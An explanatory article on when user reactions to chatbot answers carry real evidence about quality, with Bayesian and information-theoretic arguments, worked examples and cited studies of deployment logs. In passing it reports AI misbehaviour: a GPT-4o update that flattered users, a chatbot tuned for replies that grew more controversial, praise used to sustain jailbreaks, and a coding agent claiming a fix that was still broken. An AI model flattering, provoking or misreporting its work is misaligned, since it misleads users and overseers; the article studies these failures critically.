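# When user feedback tells an AI developer something the model did not already know

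## User feedback in deployment and why it may only repeat the model

User feedback on a deployed AI model is anything people do after reading an answer that might indicate how good it was, such as rating it, correcting it, asking again, copying it, thanking the model or leaving. Companies that build the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can log huge numbers of these reactions and would like to train on them. But each reaction is partly caused by the answer, so a developer who studies it may learn something about the answer's quality or may only get back what the model put into the conversation.

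Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a Python function that counts the working days between two dates. The chatbot replies with twenty lines of code and a note that the function accounts for public holidays. The user writes back "thanks, perfect". They may have run the function on last month's dates and compared the result with a calendar. They may also have liked the tidy code and friendly tone, or trusted the note about holidays without checking.

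A user may thank a model for writing a function because they ran the code, believed the model, or liked its tone. The developer's logs hold the same words in every case, but the words are much more useful if the user ran the code. If the user simply believed the model, anyone with the prompt and the answer could have predicted the thanks without knowing whether the function works. Such a reaction is an echo, meaning that it depends only on the prompt, the answer and chance. Praise for the tone has much the same weakness, since anyone can judge the tone by reading the answer. The developer needs independent evidence, meaning a reaction that should change the opinion of someone who already knows the prompt and the answer.

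The wording of a user's thanks occasionally shows that the user learned something outside the conversation, though most thanks are less informative. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), a study of a coding assistant inside Google, quotes a developer who wrote "Thanks, that fixed the build error". That developer had seen, outside the conversation, that the fix worked.

### Where reactions enter training

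A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes two further phases. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good responses. They may then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which pushes the model towards answers that people prefer.

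That last phase needs far more judgements than people can supply while training runs, so developers usually build a reward model: a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. In the standard recipe, paid annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Training then fits the scores to their choices with a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

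1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of two points gives A about an 88% chance. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the annotators had a weakness for confident prose, the scores will contain it, and soon the language model's answers will too.

Developers can also replace the annotators with an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares answers. This is cheap and fast, but *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that such judges favour longer answers and answers they generated, and that training a model on its own verdicts can amplify its biases.

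Deployment data can come in at any of these points. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes the raw data as triples of the user's task, the logged answer, and the user's next message. A developer can fine-tune on answers that users praised, use answers that drew complaints as the rejected answers in preference pairs, or convert reactions into grades for a reward model, as Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) did in *WildReward*.

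*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a training method that doesn't use a reward model. The method computes the probability of each word in the old answer twice, once with the user's follow-up message in the input and once without. Where the follow-up makes a word less likely, training lowers that word's probability. In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets something else, and writes "I said YES or NO only."

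That user clearly knew something the model did not. But all of these methods treat the user's reaction as new information about the answer, so when the reaction only repeats the model, they reward the model for whatever produced that reaction.

### What users do, and what a reaction can express

An explicit rating, such as a thumbs-down, is a reaction the user means as a verdict, while an implicit signal, such as rewording a question, is not meant that way. Typed remarks fall somewhere in between. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sort these remarks into five kinds, shown in the middle rows of this table.

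| User reaction | Example | What it can express | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or stars | A click on thumbs-down | A verdict on the whole answer | Which part failed, and whether the user checked |
| Correction | "No, I wanted..." | The error and a fix | Whether the fix is right |
| Complaint without correction | "That's incorrect" | Rejection | What is wrong |
| Rephrased request | The same question in new words | A missed aim | Whether the answer or the first wording was at fault |
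| Request for clarification | "Are you sure?" | Doubt, or a gap in the answer | Whether there is an error at all |
| Thanks or praise | "Thank you!" | Satisfaction | What the satisfaction rests on |
| Copying or editing | The user pastes the code and changes one line | Which parts the user kept | Whether the result worked later |
| Carrying on | A long reply | Engagement | Whether the user is pleased or furious |
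| Silence | The user closes the window | Very little | Whether the user finished or gave up |

Users do not always interpret a feedback button as its designer intended. In the interviews for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily chose the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for unhelpful answers. But some of those given a scenario about a harmful answer or a technical fault looked for another way to report it, because they saw the buttons as only a vote. A low number of thumbs-down ratings on harmful answers could therefore mean that users reported the harm elsewhere or did not report it at all.

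*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem with a tool that writes comments on research papers and has a button for marking them as resolved. Users clicked the button on 24% of the comments they had upvoted and 41% of those they had downvoted, so some were evidently using it to dismiss bad comments.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) compared users' feedback on messages from Meta's public chatbot, BlenderBot 3, with crowdworkers' judgments of those messages. Three crowdworkers judged each message. They called 82.5% of unrated messages good, compared with 89.7% of those users had liked, 53.2% of those flagged as nonsensical and 38.4% of those flagged as off topic. A complaint was therefore a much stronger signal of how crowdworkers would judge a message than a like was. Their votes are an imperfect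 measure of quality, because the crowdworkers did not know what the user wanted. Some of the flagged messages they called good may still have been nonsense to the user.

Implicit signals require no effort from the user, but they are even easier to misread. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained classifiers on BlenderBot's logs to predict how users would respond, then had the chatbot draft twenty messages and send the one with the best predicted response. When the target was any reply from the user, the share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5%, since provoking people often gets them to reply. Human judges liked these messages no better than before. When the target was a joyful reply of at least five words, controversial messages fell to 8.5% and the judges preferred the chatbot's new messages.

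### The public conversation data

Companies keep most of their logs private, so published research on user reactions relies on a few public collections. The people in those collections took part for different reasons.

For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues put two free chatbots on the website Hugging Face, one running on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4, and asked visitors for permission to publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. In a sample of the English prompts, 62% asked for help with writing and about 7% concerned code. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, is larger, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes of activity late in the period, much of which was not conversation, and used only the data from before September 2024.

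LMSYS-Chat-1M is about the same size. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected it between April and August 2023 on the site that hosts Chatbot Arena, where visitors can compare two anonymous models side by side. It covers 25 models and about 210,000 IP addresses, and most of the questions concern software. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models.

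What praise means depends on what users are trying to do. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, scored the quality of the prompts that came before positive, negative and randomly chosen reactions. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise scored highest, which is consistent with users setting clear, hard tasks and getting good answers. In LMSYS, they scored lowest, and many came from users who were trying to "jailbreak" the model (get it to break its safety rules) and praised it to keep it going. A developer who trained on all the praised responses in LMSYS would therefore be training partly on successful jailbreaks.

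Shi and colleagues built WildFeedback from existing WildChat conversations, using GPT-4 to find messages in which users seemed satisfied or dissatisfied. This produced 20,281 preference pairs. In the main version, the rejected answer is the one the user complained about, and GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer afterwards from a summary of what the user seemed to want. The user never saw the preferred answer, so the pair contains a real person's evidence against one answer but only a model's guess that the other is better.

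### How often users say anything

Peng and colleagues drew 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, each with an answer and the user's next message, and had a language model classify that message. About 82% were neutral, meaning they gave no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers read a sample by hand and found that about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. The data cover only users who wrote again, and by Zhao and colleagues' count, 59% of WildChat conversations end after a single answer.

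Other counts differ widely, mostly because the researchers counted different things. Shi and colleagues found feedback in 12.8% of WildChat's longer conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues read 223 conversations from LMSYS and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of them, with 9 of those cases positive. Liu and colleagues labelled the messages in 34 WildChat conversations and counted 30 of the 34 second messages as feedback, along with 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Those labels can be right only if nearly any request for more detail counts as a comment on the last answer. Peng and colleagues' stricter figure is a safer guide to how often users say outright that an answer was good or bad.

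Explicit ratings are scarcer. In Nam and colleagues' study, developers gave a thumbs up or down on 0.6% of turns, while about 8% of turns contained readable sentiment, with seven negative turns for each positive one. BlenderBot 3 received ratings on about 4.5% of its messages, but its makers had put it online to collect them.

Complaints outnumber thanks in nearly all of this data. Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer the sensible explanation that correcting a model may get the user a better answer, while thanking it gets them nothing. But a large study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), *How People Use ChatGPT*, analysed a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations and points the other way. Positive interactions outnumbered negative ones by more than four to one by the middle of that year, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025).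 An automated classifier labelled the interactions, and it probably inferred satisfaction in many places where the user had not expressed any, which would account for much of the gap.

### From self-feeding chatbots to present practice

Learning from deployment is older than ChatGPT. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a small-talk chatbot that estimated its partner's satisfaction after each message. If the estimate was high, the partner's next message became an example for the chatbot to imitate. If it was low, the chatbot apologised and asked "What should I have said instead?", and the researchers later trained it to predict the reply. They never used the chatbot's own messages as examples, because training a model on its own output can reinforce its existing failures. The partners were paid crowdworkers, so the study could not show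 what the public would do.

In August 2022, Meta opened a chatbot to any adult in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose a reason after a thumbs-down, and sometimes suggest a better reply. The researchers wanted real users because paid workers follow instructions and may not talk about what real users care about. They also expected trolls, and about 30% of participants held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. Xu and colleagues then trained a successor on the data, with filters against bad feedback, and evaluators rated 94.4% of its responses as good, up from 85.3% for the earlier model.

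Developers now have a further reason to want this data, because a program that can test code cannot check whether a letter to a landlord did what its writer hoped. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that users can provide this information. They gave a strong model answers from real conversations that had drawn complaints and asked it to improve them. It fixed the problem in 70% of cases on its own and in 89% when it could also read the complaint. An LLM judge decided what counted as fixed, and on the real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it is still believable that the complaints helped. Some users know things that the model does not, though others merely like what they hear, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update to GPT-4o began to flatter people.

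Before training on a "thanks, perfect" left under the working-days function, a developer needs to ask whether the user knew something the model lacked, such as which holidays their office observes. If so, the developer also needs to ask whether the user could have checked the code and had time to do so before replying. The user might have written the same words about a broken function if the model had given the same assurance that it worked. Other people received similar code and wrote nothing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which draws on thumbs ratings of Claude, warns that people who rate are a self-selected group and may react mostly to very good or very bad answers. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a language model to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations. In 79% of the failures it found, the user had given no sign that anything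 was wrong.

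## How to tell whether a reaction adds information

The "thanks, perfect" under the working-days function is evidence of correct code only if users are less likely to write it when the function fails. To state this exactly, let X be the prompt, Y the model's answer, Q whether the answer was good (1) or not (0), F the user's reaction, and E the user's private evidence. E is whatever the user knows or observes that the model lacks, such as the result of running the code or their office's list of holidays.

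### Echoes and independent evidence

Someone who has read the prompt and the answer already has an opinion about Q. They might think the function is right with probability 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. When they learn the reaction, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × P(F | Q = 1, X, Y) / P(F | Q = 0, X, Y).

The vertical bar means "given", and the fraction is a likelihood ratio. It compares the probability of the reaction if the answer was good with its probability if the answer was bad. If thanks are equally probable either way, the ratio is 1, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and the thanks are an echo. If the ratio is anything other than 1, the reaction is independent evidence.

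Information theory combines all the possible reactions into one number. It measures uncertainty as entropy, written H, in bits: a fair coin has 1 bit, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has 0.72, and a certainty has none. The average amount by which the reaction reduces uncertainty about Q, for someone who already has the prompt and the answer, is the conditional mutual information:

I(Q;F | X,Y) = H(Q | X,Y) − H(Q | X,Y,F).

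MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Information measures* prove that I(Q;F | X,Y) is never negative, and that it is zero exactly when F and Q are independent given X and Y. So F is an echo if this quantity is zero. An echo can still vary with the user's mood or an accidental click, because neither is related to whether the answer was good.

Unless the comparison accounts for the question X and the answer Y, a reaction that adds no information can look like evidence. Suppose half of all questions are easy, and the model gets 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right. Users never check the answers, but they approve 90% of those to easy questions and 50% of those to hard ones because hard questions put them in a worse mood. In the logs, 84% of the approved answers are right, against 70% of the others. Within each group of questions, however, approved answers are right exactly as often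 as the rest, so the approval adds nothing for anyone who has read the question. A developer who looked only at the overall percentages could mistake it for new evidence of quality.

Philosophers have studied the same problem in expert testimony. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how much weight a layperson should give a second expert who agrees with the first, and used the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Under Bayes' rule, their agreement carries no weight. Even a follower who adopts the guru's opinions only 40% of the time adds nothing, if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A user who takes a chatbot's word for it is also a non-discriminating reflector, and a thousand such users add no more information than one. The problem gets worse when people also copy each other.

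A user's reaction can still be evidence after the model has influenced their thinking. In Goldman's account, a second expert may start from the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first one missed, and agree only after answering them. That agreement is evidence because the second expert might have disagreed if the claim were false. The same applies to a user who reads the chatbot's note about public holidays and then tries to think of a holiday it would miss.

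### A reaction cannot carry what the user did not know

Users can respond to an answer's quality only through something they know or notice. For a given prompt and answer, then, F depends on Q only through E, and it follows that

I(Q;F | X,Y) ≤ I(Q;E | X,Y).

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. The proof needs only the chain rule for information: what two things together reveal about Q equals what one of them reveals plus what the other adds. Applying the rule to E and F in both orders gives

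I(Q;E,F | X,Y) = I(Q;E | X,Y) + I(Q;F | X,Y,E)

I(Q;E,F | X,Y) = I(Q;F | X,Y) + I(Q;E | X,Y,F).

The last term of the upper line is zero, because someone who already had all the user's private evidence would learn nothing more about Q from the reaction. The left-hand sides are equal, so

I(Q;E | X,Y) = I(Q;F | X,Y) + I(Q;E | X,Y,F).

The final term cannot be negative, so the reaction carries no more information than the private evidence. Course notes from UMass Amherst give the same steps for the simpler case without X and Y.

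If a user has no private evidence that bears on the answer, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero and the reaction must be an echo. If the user does have such evidence, the leftover term I(Q;E | X,Y,F) measures how much of its information is missing from the reaction. For example, the term is large when a user sees the model's code crash but politely thanks the model anyway.

The simulations in *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) show both kinds of loss. Small language models worked through tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a second model judged successful from the user's reaction, without seeing the result. In an online shop, the simulated shoppers knew whether the purchase was right but often gave up politely. One version of the second model mistook 15.8% of the give-ups and polite complaints for success. A later version first checked whether the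 user had clearly judged the result rather than given thanks for the effort. This cut the error rate to 1.0%, though it also recognised fewer real approvals. A more careful reading of the reactions could therefore recover more of what the shoppers knew.

In the customer-service tasks, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database where the agent was supposed to make their change. They thanked the agent sincerely, and the reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but the agent had failed the task in 80% of the conversations the reader accepted for training. A more accurate reader would not have helped, because the customers did not know whether the agent had made the change.

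In that study's airline tasks, before any training, the reader found approval after 30% of the failed tasks but only 6% of the successful ones. Some of these tasks required the agent to refuse what the customer wanted, which may explain why customers were annoyed when the agent succeeded. The percentages are rough because there were only 34 approvals across all the tasks. Mutual information has no sign, so a reaction can be strong evidence of the opposite of what it seems to express. The reaction may also be an echo of the conversation, if anyone who read the refusal could have predicted the annoyance.

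The inequality still holds when a developer collects more reactions. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an entire training set. A trained model can learn no more about the subject of its feedback than what the contexts already reveal plus what the labels add. If every label only repeats information already in its context, the labels add nothing, however many there are.

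*Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) draws a practical rule from a similar argument. The rule, called the coverage principle, is that feedback helps only as far as its source can observe the fault. Li and Shi asked a model that can read images to judge screenshots of 15 figures, and it called 14 of them perfect. Software that measured the layout found only three without defects. The screenshots had cut off some of the faults, and others were too small for the model to notice. The same rule applies to people. A user who tries the working-days function on two dates in March has private evidence, but none about how the function handles Christmas.

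### When the prompt and the answer already settle the matter

The definition works poorly for mathematical proofs. Suppose the prompt X states a theorem and the answer Y is a proof. Together they determine whether the proof is valid, so H(Q | X,Y) is zero. No uncertainty is left for a reaction F to remove, so I(Q;F | X,Y) is also zero for every possible reaction. By the formula, a professor who points out that the fourth line divides by zero adds no information, even though a model that had missed the error could use the comment to fix it.

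Much of programming is like this too. Once the user has specified the holidays, the text of the function determines whether it counts correctly, so a perfect reader could work that out without running it.

The formula goes wrong because it assumes a reader who can reason without limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting paradox. In classical information theory, a deterministic calculation cannot meaningfully add information, yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms, and the game-playing program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength from the rules alone. The paper resolves the paradox by making information depend on how much computation the observer can do.

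*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed a measure of this sort. One of its examples is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans in the classical sense, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them. They contain almost none for someone who cannot break the code, and decrypting them creates information that person can use.

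To define usable information, Xu and colleagues start from a set V of predictors that the reader is able to run. Each predictor gives a probability for Q, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true. The lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach takes the place of ordinary entropy, with the symbol H_V. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the measure to what one source of information adds to another. For user reactions, their version becomes

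I_V(F → Q | X,Y) = H_V(Q | X,Y) − H_V(Q | X,Y,F).

If V contains every possible function, this reduces to the ordinary formula, and the professor's remark adds no information. But suppose the best predictor in V can only give each proof an 80% chance of being valid. Then 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain about each proof, and the professor can remove most of it. For training, therefore, whether evidence is independent depends on what the particular model can work out.

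Li and Shi's own experiments show why the distinction is needed. They argue that a model cannot learn anything it did not already know by rereading its own output. But when they had a model criticise and revise its own code on 15 hard tasks, without running it, the number of correct programs rose from 10 to 13. With the error messages from test runs, it rose from 11 to 14, and the model used far fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). These are single runs on a small set, so the difference between 13 and 14 means little. In terms of usable information, we would still expect rereading to help, because the model had not yet drawn every conclusion available to it. Li and Shi acknowledge that their inequality limits information and does not directly limit quality.

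Hewitt and colleagues' version also comes with a way to measure it. They used it to study what the inner layers of language models encode about grammar, but it carries over to reactions:

1. Collect exchanges for which the true outcome is available from some other source, such as hidden tests or an expert's review.
2. Train one predictor of that outcome on the prompt and the answer, with a blank where the reaction would go.
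3. Train another on the prompt, the answer and the reaction.
4. Compare their average penalties on exchanges that neither has seen. The drop from one to the other estimates the usable information in the reaction, in bits.

Comparing a predictor that sees only the reaction with one that sees only the answer does not show whether the reaction adds information, as Hewitt and colleagues explain. Suppose users notice only the rare errors that the model always misses. Their reactions alone would predict quality worse than the answer alone does, so a developer relying on this comparison would dismiss them, even though they supply exactly the information the model lacks.

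The test depends on having a good predictor. If the predictor is too weak to follow the code, a reaction to something plainly visible there will look informative, and the developer will credit users with knowledge that a better model could have got from the answer. The sensible choice is the strongest model available, with plenty of time to reason. Experiments in which a model revises an answer with and without the user's complaint need the same precaution.

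A reaction can also lose its value as models improve. A correction to a calculation is useful only until a model can do the calculation itself. But a correction about which holidays a user's office observes stays useful however capable the model becomes, because the model cannot work them out by reasoning.

### Questions of taste and questions of fact

So far, Q has been a property of an answer that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, but for questions of taste it does. If someone asks for a birthday poem and "good" means that they like it, their sincere reaction is close to conclusive. Praise for a friendly tone is good evidence that this user likes a friendly tone, even though it doesn't show whether code runs.

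That authority covers only the user's own preferences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. A developer can learn from the remark what this person wanted, but almost nothing about what the next person who asks for pasta will want. The researchers used a language model to classify which complaints in real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it selected 47.9% of them. A human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications. If they are roughly right, about half of the complaints are useful mainly for personalising answers, and a developer who trained a general model on all of them would teach it to apply some users' preferences to everyone.

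Many requests involve both things the user can judge well and things they can't. A user who asks for a letter to a landlord can judge whether the letter sounds like them, but their satisfaction is weak evidence that it cites the right notice period. A developer has to decide what Q means before asking how much a reaction reveals about it. That includes deciding whether Q means good for this user or good for anyone with the same question.

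### A worked example of checking and approval

Suppose a model's answers to some kind of question are right with probability 0.8, as far as anyone can tell from the prompt and the answer. Each user checks the answer with probability v. Users who check object to 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, while those who don't check always approve.

In an example where 800 of 1,000 answers are right and every user checks (v = 1), both approvals and complaints are strong evidence of whether an answer is right. Users approve 760 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, so an approved answer has a 97.4% chance of being right. They complain about the other 40 right answers and 180 wrong ones, so an answer that draws a complaint has an 18.2% chance of being right.

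Now suppose only one user in five checks the answer. The 800 users who do not check approve everything, including 640 right answers and 160 wrong ones. The users who check approve 152 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Of the 956 approved answers, 792 are right, or 82.8%, so an approval raises the probability that an answer is right by less than three percentage points. There are only 44 complaints, but 36 of them are about wrong answers, so the chance that an answer is right after a complaint is still 18.2%.

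Approval becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right as fewer users check it, because users who don't check add approvals but no complaints. If v is the share of users who check, approval is (1 − 0.05v) / (1 − 0.9v) times as likely after a right answer as after a wrong one. This likelihood ratio falls from 9.5 when everyone checks to about 1.2 at v = 0.2. A complaint is 0.9v / 0.05v = 18 times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one. Because v cancels, less checking reduces the number of complaints but not how informative each one is.

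That assumes nobody complains without checking, but some real users are likely to. If 10% of the users who don't check complain anyway, perhaps because the answer was long or they disliked its manner, then at v = 0.2 they add 64 complaints about right answers and 16 about wrong ones. Most complaints then come from people who never checked, and an answer that gets a complaint has a 58.1% chance of being right. The table shows how quickly this problem grows as fewer users check.

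| Users who check | Chance the answer is right after approval | After a complaint, if non-checkers never complain | After a complaint, if 10% of non-checkers complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.4% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 87.6% | 18.2% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 82.8% | 18.2% | 58.1% |
| 5% | 80.7% | 18.2% | 73.6% |

The approval column assumes that non-checkers always approve. If a tenth of them complain instead, approval at v = 0.2 becomes very slightly better evidence, at 83.1%, because fewer of the approvals come from non-checkers.

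The average reaction carries 0.44 bits of information when every user checks the answer, 0.06 when a fifth check (v = 0.2) and the rest always approve, and 0.03 when a fifth check and the rest sometimes complain. A developer could try to compensate by collecting more reactions. In the second case, about twelve approvals of the same answer are as informative as one from a user who certainly checked, but only if the twelve users decide independently whether to check and do not all miss the same error.

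The BlenderBot 3 ratings resemble the bottom half of the table. A like was weak evidence and a complaint was stronger, but crowdworkers approved of about half the messages that users had flagged as nonsensical. The resemblance is only suggestive, but it would be risky to assume that people complain only after checking. The example also assumes that every user reacts, and in practice most do not.

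### Predictable evidence and surprising noise

A reaction can add information even if a model could have predicted it. In the worked example, 78% of users approve when everyone checks, so a model that always predicted approval would usually be right. Each approval still raises the chance that the answer is correct from 80% to 97.4%. The model can predict that most users will approve without being able to identify which answers will be exceptions. It might even be able to write the complaint about a missing holiday in advance without being able to identify whether a particular function deserves it.

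A predictable reaction can still add information unless it is completely predictable. The information in a reaction can't exceed the uncertainty about what the reaction will be, so if the prompt and the answer make it certain that the user will say thanks, the developer learns nothing from the thanks.

Good evidence also misleads in individual cases. If a careful user misses an error and approves the answer, a developer who relies on that approval lowers their estimate of the probability that the answer is wrong from 20% to 2.6%, even though it is wrong. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for single cases, which is negative whenever the predictor would have done better without the evidence. The average over many cases can still be well above zero.

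Surprise is an equally poor guide in the other direction. *Novelty or Surprise?* distinguishes two quantities called surprise. Surprisal is minus the logarithm of an event's probability, so it is large for anything rare. Bayesian surprise is how much the event changes the observer's beliefs. The usual illustration is television static. Any particular pattern of dots is extremely improbable, but *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* points out that surprisal measures only how predictable something is, not whether it is useful.

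When all users check the answer, a complaint has a surprisal of 2.2 bits and lowers the chance that the answer is right from 80% to 18.2%. If nobody checks and one user in ten complains at random, a complaint is rarer, with a surprisal of 3.3 bits, but the chance stays at 80%.

Mistaking unpredictability for information has caused trouble in machine learning before. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested software agents that were rewarded for encountering things they had failed to predict. The researchers put a television in a maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. A developer who chose as training data the reactions a model had predicted worst would run a similar risk, because trolling and stray clicks are also hard to predict.

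## What users know that the model does not

Suppose a user runs the working-days function on last month's dates and gets 21 days where the payroll has 20, because their office closes on the founder's birthday. The user now has two pieces of private evidence that the model lacked when it wrote the code, the failed test and the office holiday. Private evidence comes from several sources, and some of it will stay unavailable to models much longer than the rest.

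| What the user has | Example with the working-days function | What could give a model the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aim and taste | They need the count for invoices, so half-days matter | Asking the user |
| Local facts | The office closes on the founder's birthday | Access to the office calendar |
| Expertise | A payroll clerk knows the rules for part-time staff | More training, or a reference book |
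| The result of using the answer | The function returns 21 instead of 20 | Running the code on known dates |
| Later consequences | An employee disputes their pay in March | Access to the records in March |

Real programmers' messages contain most of these. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions of people working with coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands by themselves. A language model sorted the users' objections into corrections, rejections and failure reports. In one correction, the user pointed out that the agent had overlooked a data field that was already available. In one rejection, the user undid the agent's work and asked for a completely different approach. In one failure report, the user saw that a feature the agent said it had fixed was still broken, and sent a screenshot.

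In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Peng and colleagues counted only 17% of follow-up messages in WildChat as negative. Part of the difference is probably that programmers can often see straight away whether something works. But Baumann and colleagues also counted any redirection as pushback. Users in that study had all chosen to publish their logs, and the dataset contains no sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely.

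The logs also record which of the agent's lines the user kept, an early consequence of the agent's work. About 59% of the code that agents produced survived into a commit, a saved version of the project. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 cases nothing like the deleted code reappeared, so most deletions were real rejections. Survival is harder to interpret, because users have often not yet seen the consequences of the code they keep. They kept 65% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly everything, compared with 56% where they shared the writing, but the researchers point out that users in the nearly all-agent sessions may have looked less closely. Commits from those sessions also introduced about three times as many potential security flaws per line as commits from the shared ones.

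### Which private evidence will last

Complaints that rest on general knowledge or a quick test should become less useful as models improve, while those that rest on the user's aims or surroundings, like the earlier correction about office holidays, should stay useful for longer. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows both patterns in an experiment with somewhat older models. GPT-4o shortened 500 real reports of problems in Python software, removing important details. A coding agent then tried to solve each problem from the short version, either alone or after questioning a simulated user who had the full report. The simulated user could reveal only what the report contained and which files needed changing. Unit tests, which automatically check whether code behaves as it should, determined whether the agent had solved the problem.

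All six models solved significantly more problems when they could ask questions, with gains of up to 74% over working alone. They nearly always learned something about the error or the behaviour the user expected. Sometimes they also asked where the relevant files were, which they could have found out by searching the code. Knowing the file locations was much less useful to the stronger models.

| Model | Problems solved without the file locations | With the file locations |
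|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 37.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55.4% | 52.4% |

The comparison is rough because each model chose when to ask and may have asked on different kinds of problem, but the pattern makes sense. Claude Sonnet 4 could find the files by exploring the code, and when it had no user to question, it compensated for some of the missing description in the same way. Current agents are much stronger and should need even less of this help. But if two behaviours are both reasonable and nothing in the code shows which one the user wants, an agent can't find out by searching the code better.

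Users also can't always answer a model's questions. DeepSeek-V2's questions were often about implementation details that the person reporting a problem would be unlikely to know. If a user guesses the answer, the model gets a confident reply that isn't based on any private evidence.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. This suggests that experts' knowledge still counts in deciding what to do, though it doesn't show that their reactions were better evidence. For example, an accountant may no longer catch many errors in a model's arithmetic but still know which of two correct reports the tax office will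 want.

A model can't know the later consequences of its answer when it gives it, because they haven't happened yet. But AI systems can sometimes learn of them afterward without hearing from users. An agent with permission to read the payroll in March, for example, could discover the disputed payment by itself. How long users keep their advantage in knowing local facts and consequences therefore depends mostly on how much access people give to AI systems.

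### Starting again with a stronger model

Researchers disagree about whether users' complaints help a model write better answers. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 exchanges each from LMSYS and WildChat in which a user had apparently complained. They had GPT-4o-mini answer each request twice, once seeing only the request and once also seeing the old answer and the complaint. GPT-4o-mini was stronger than most of the models that had written the original answers.

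When a reward model's input included the complaint, it rated the answer written with feedback above the other in 48% of the LMSYS cases and 44% of the WildChat cases, so the feedback brought no advantage. When the input contained only the original request, the figures fell to 19% and 9%.

The researchers also used the new answers to train two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations at a time. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which contains longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers on both. The table gives the scores for training on WildChat.

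| GPT-4o-mini answers used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

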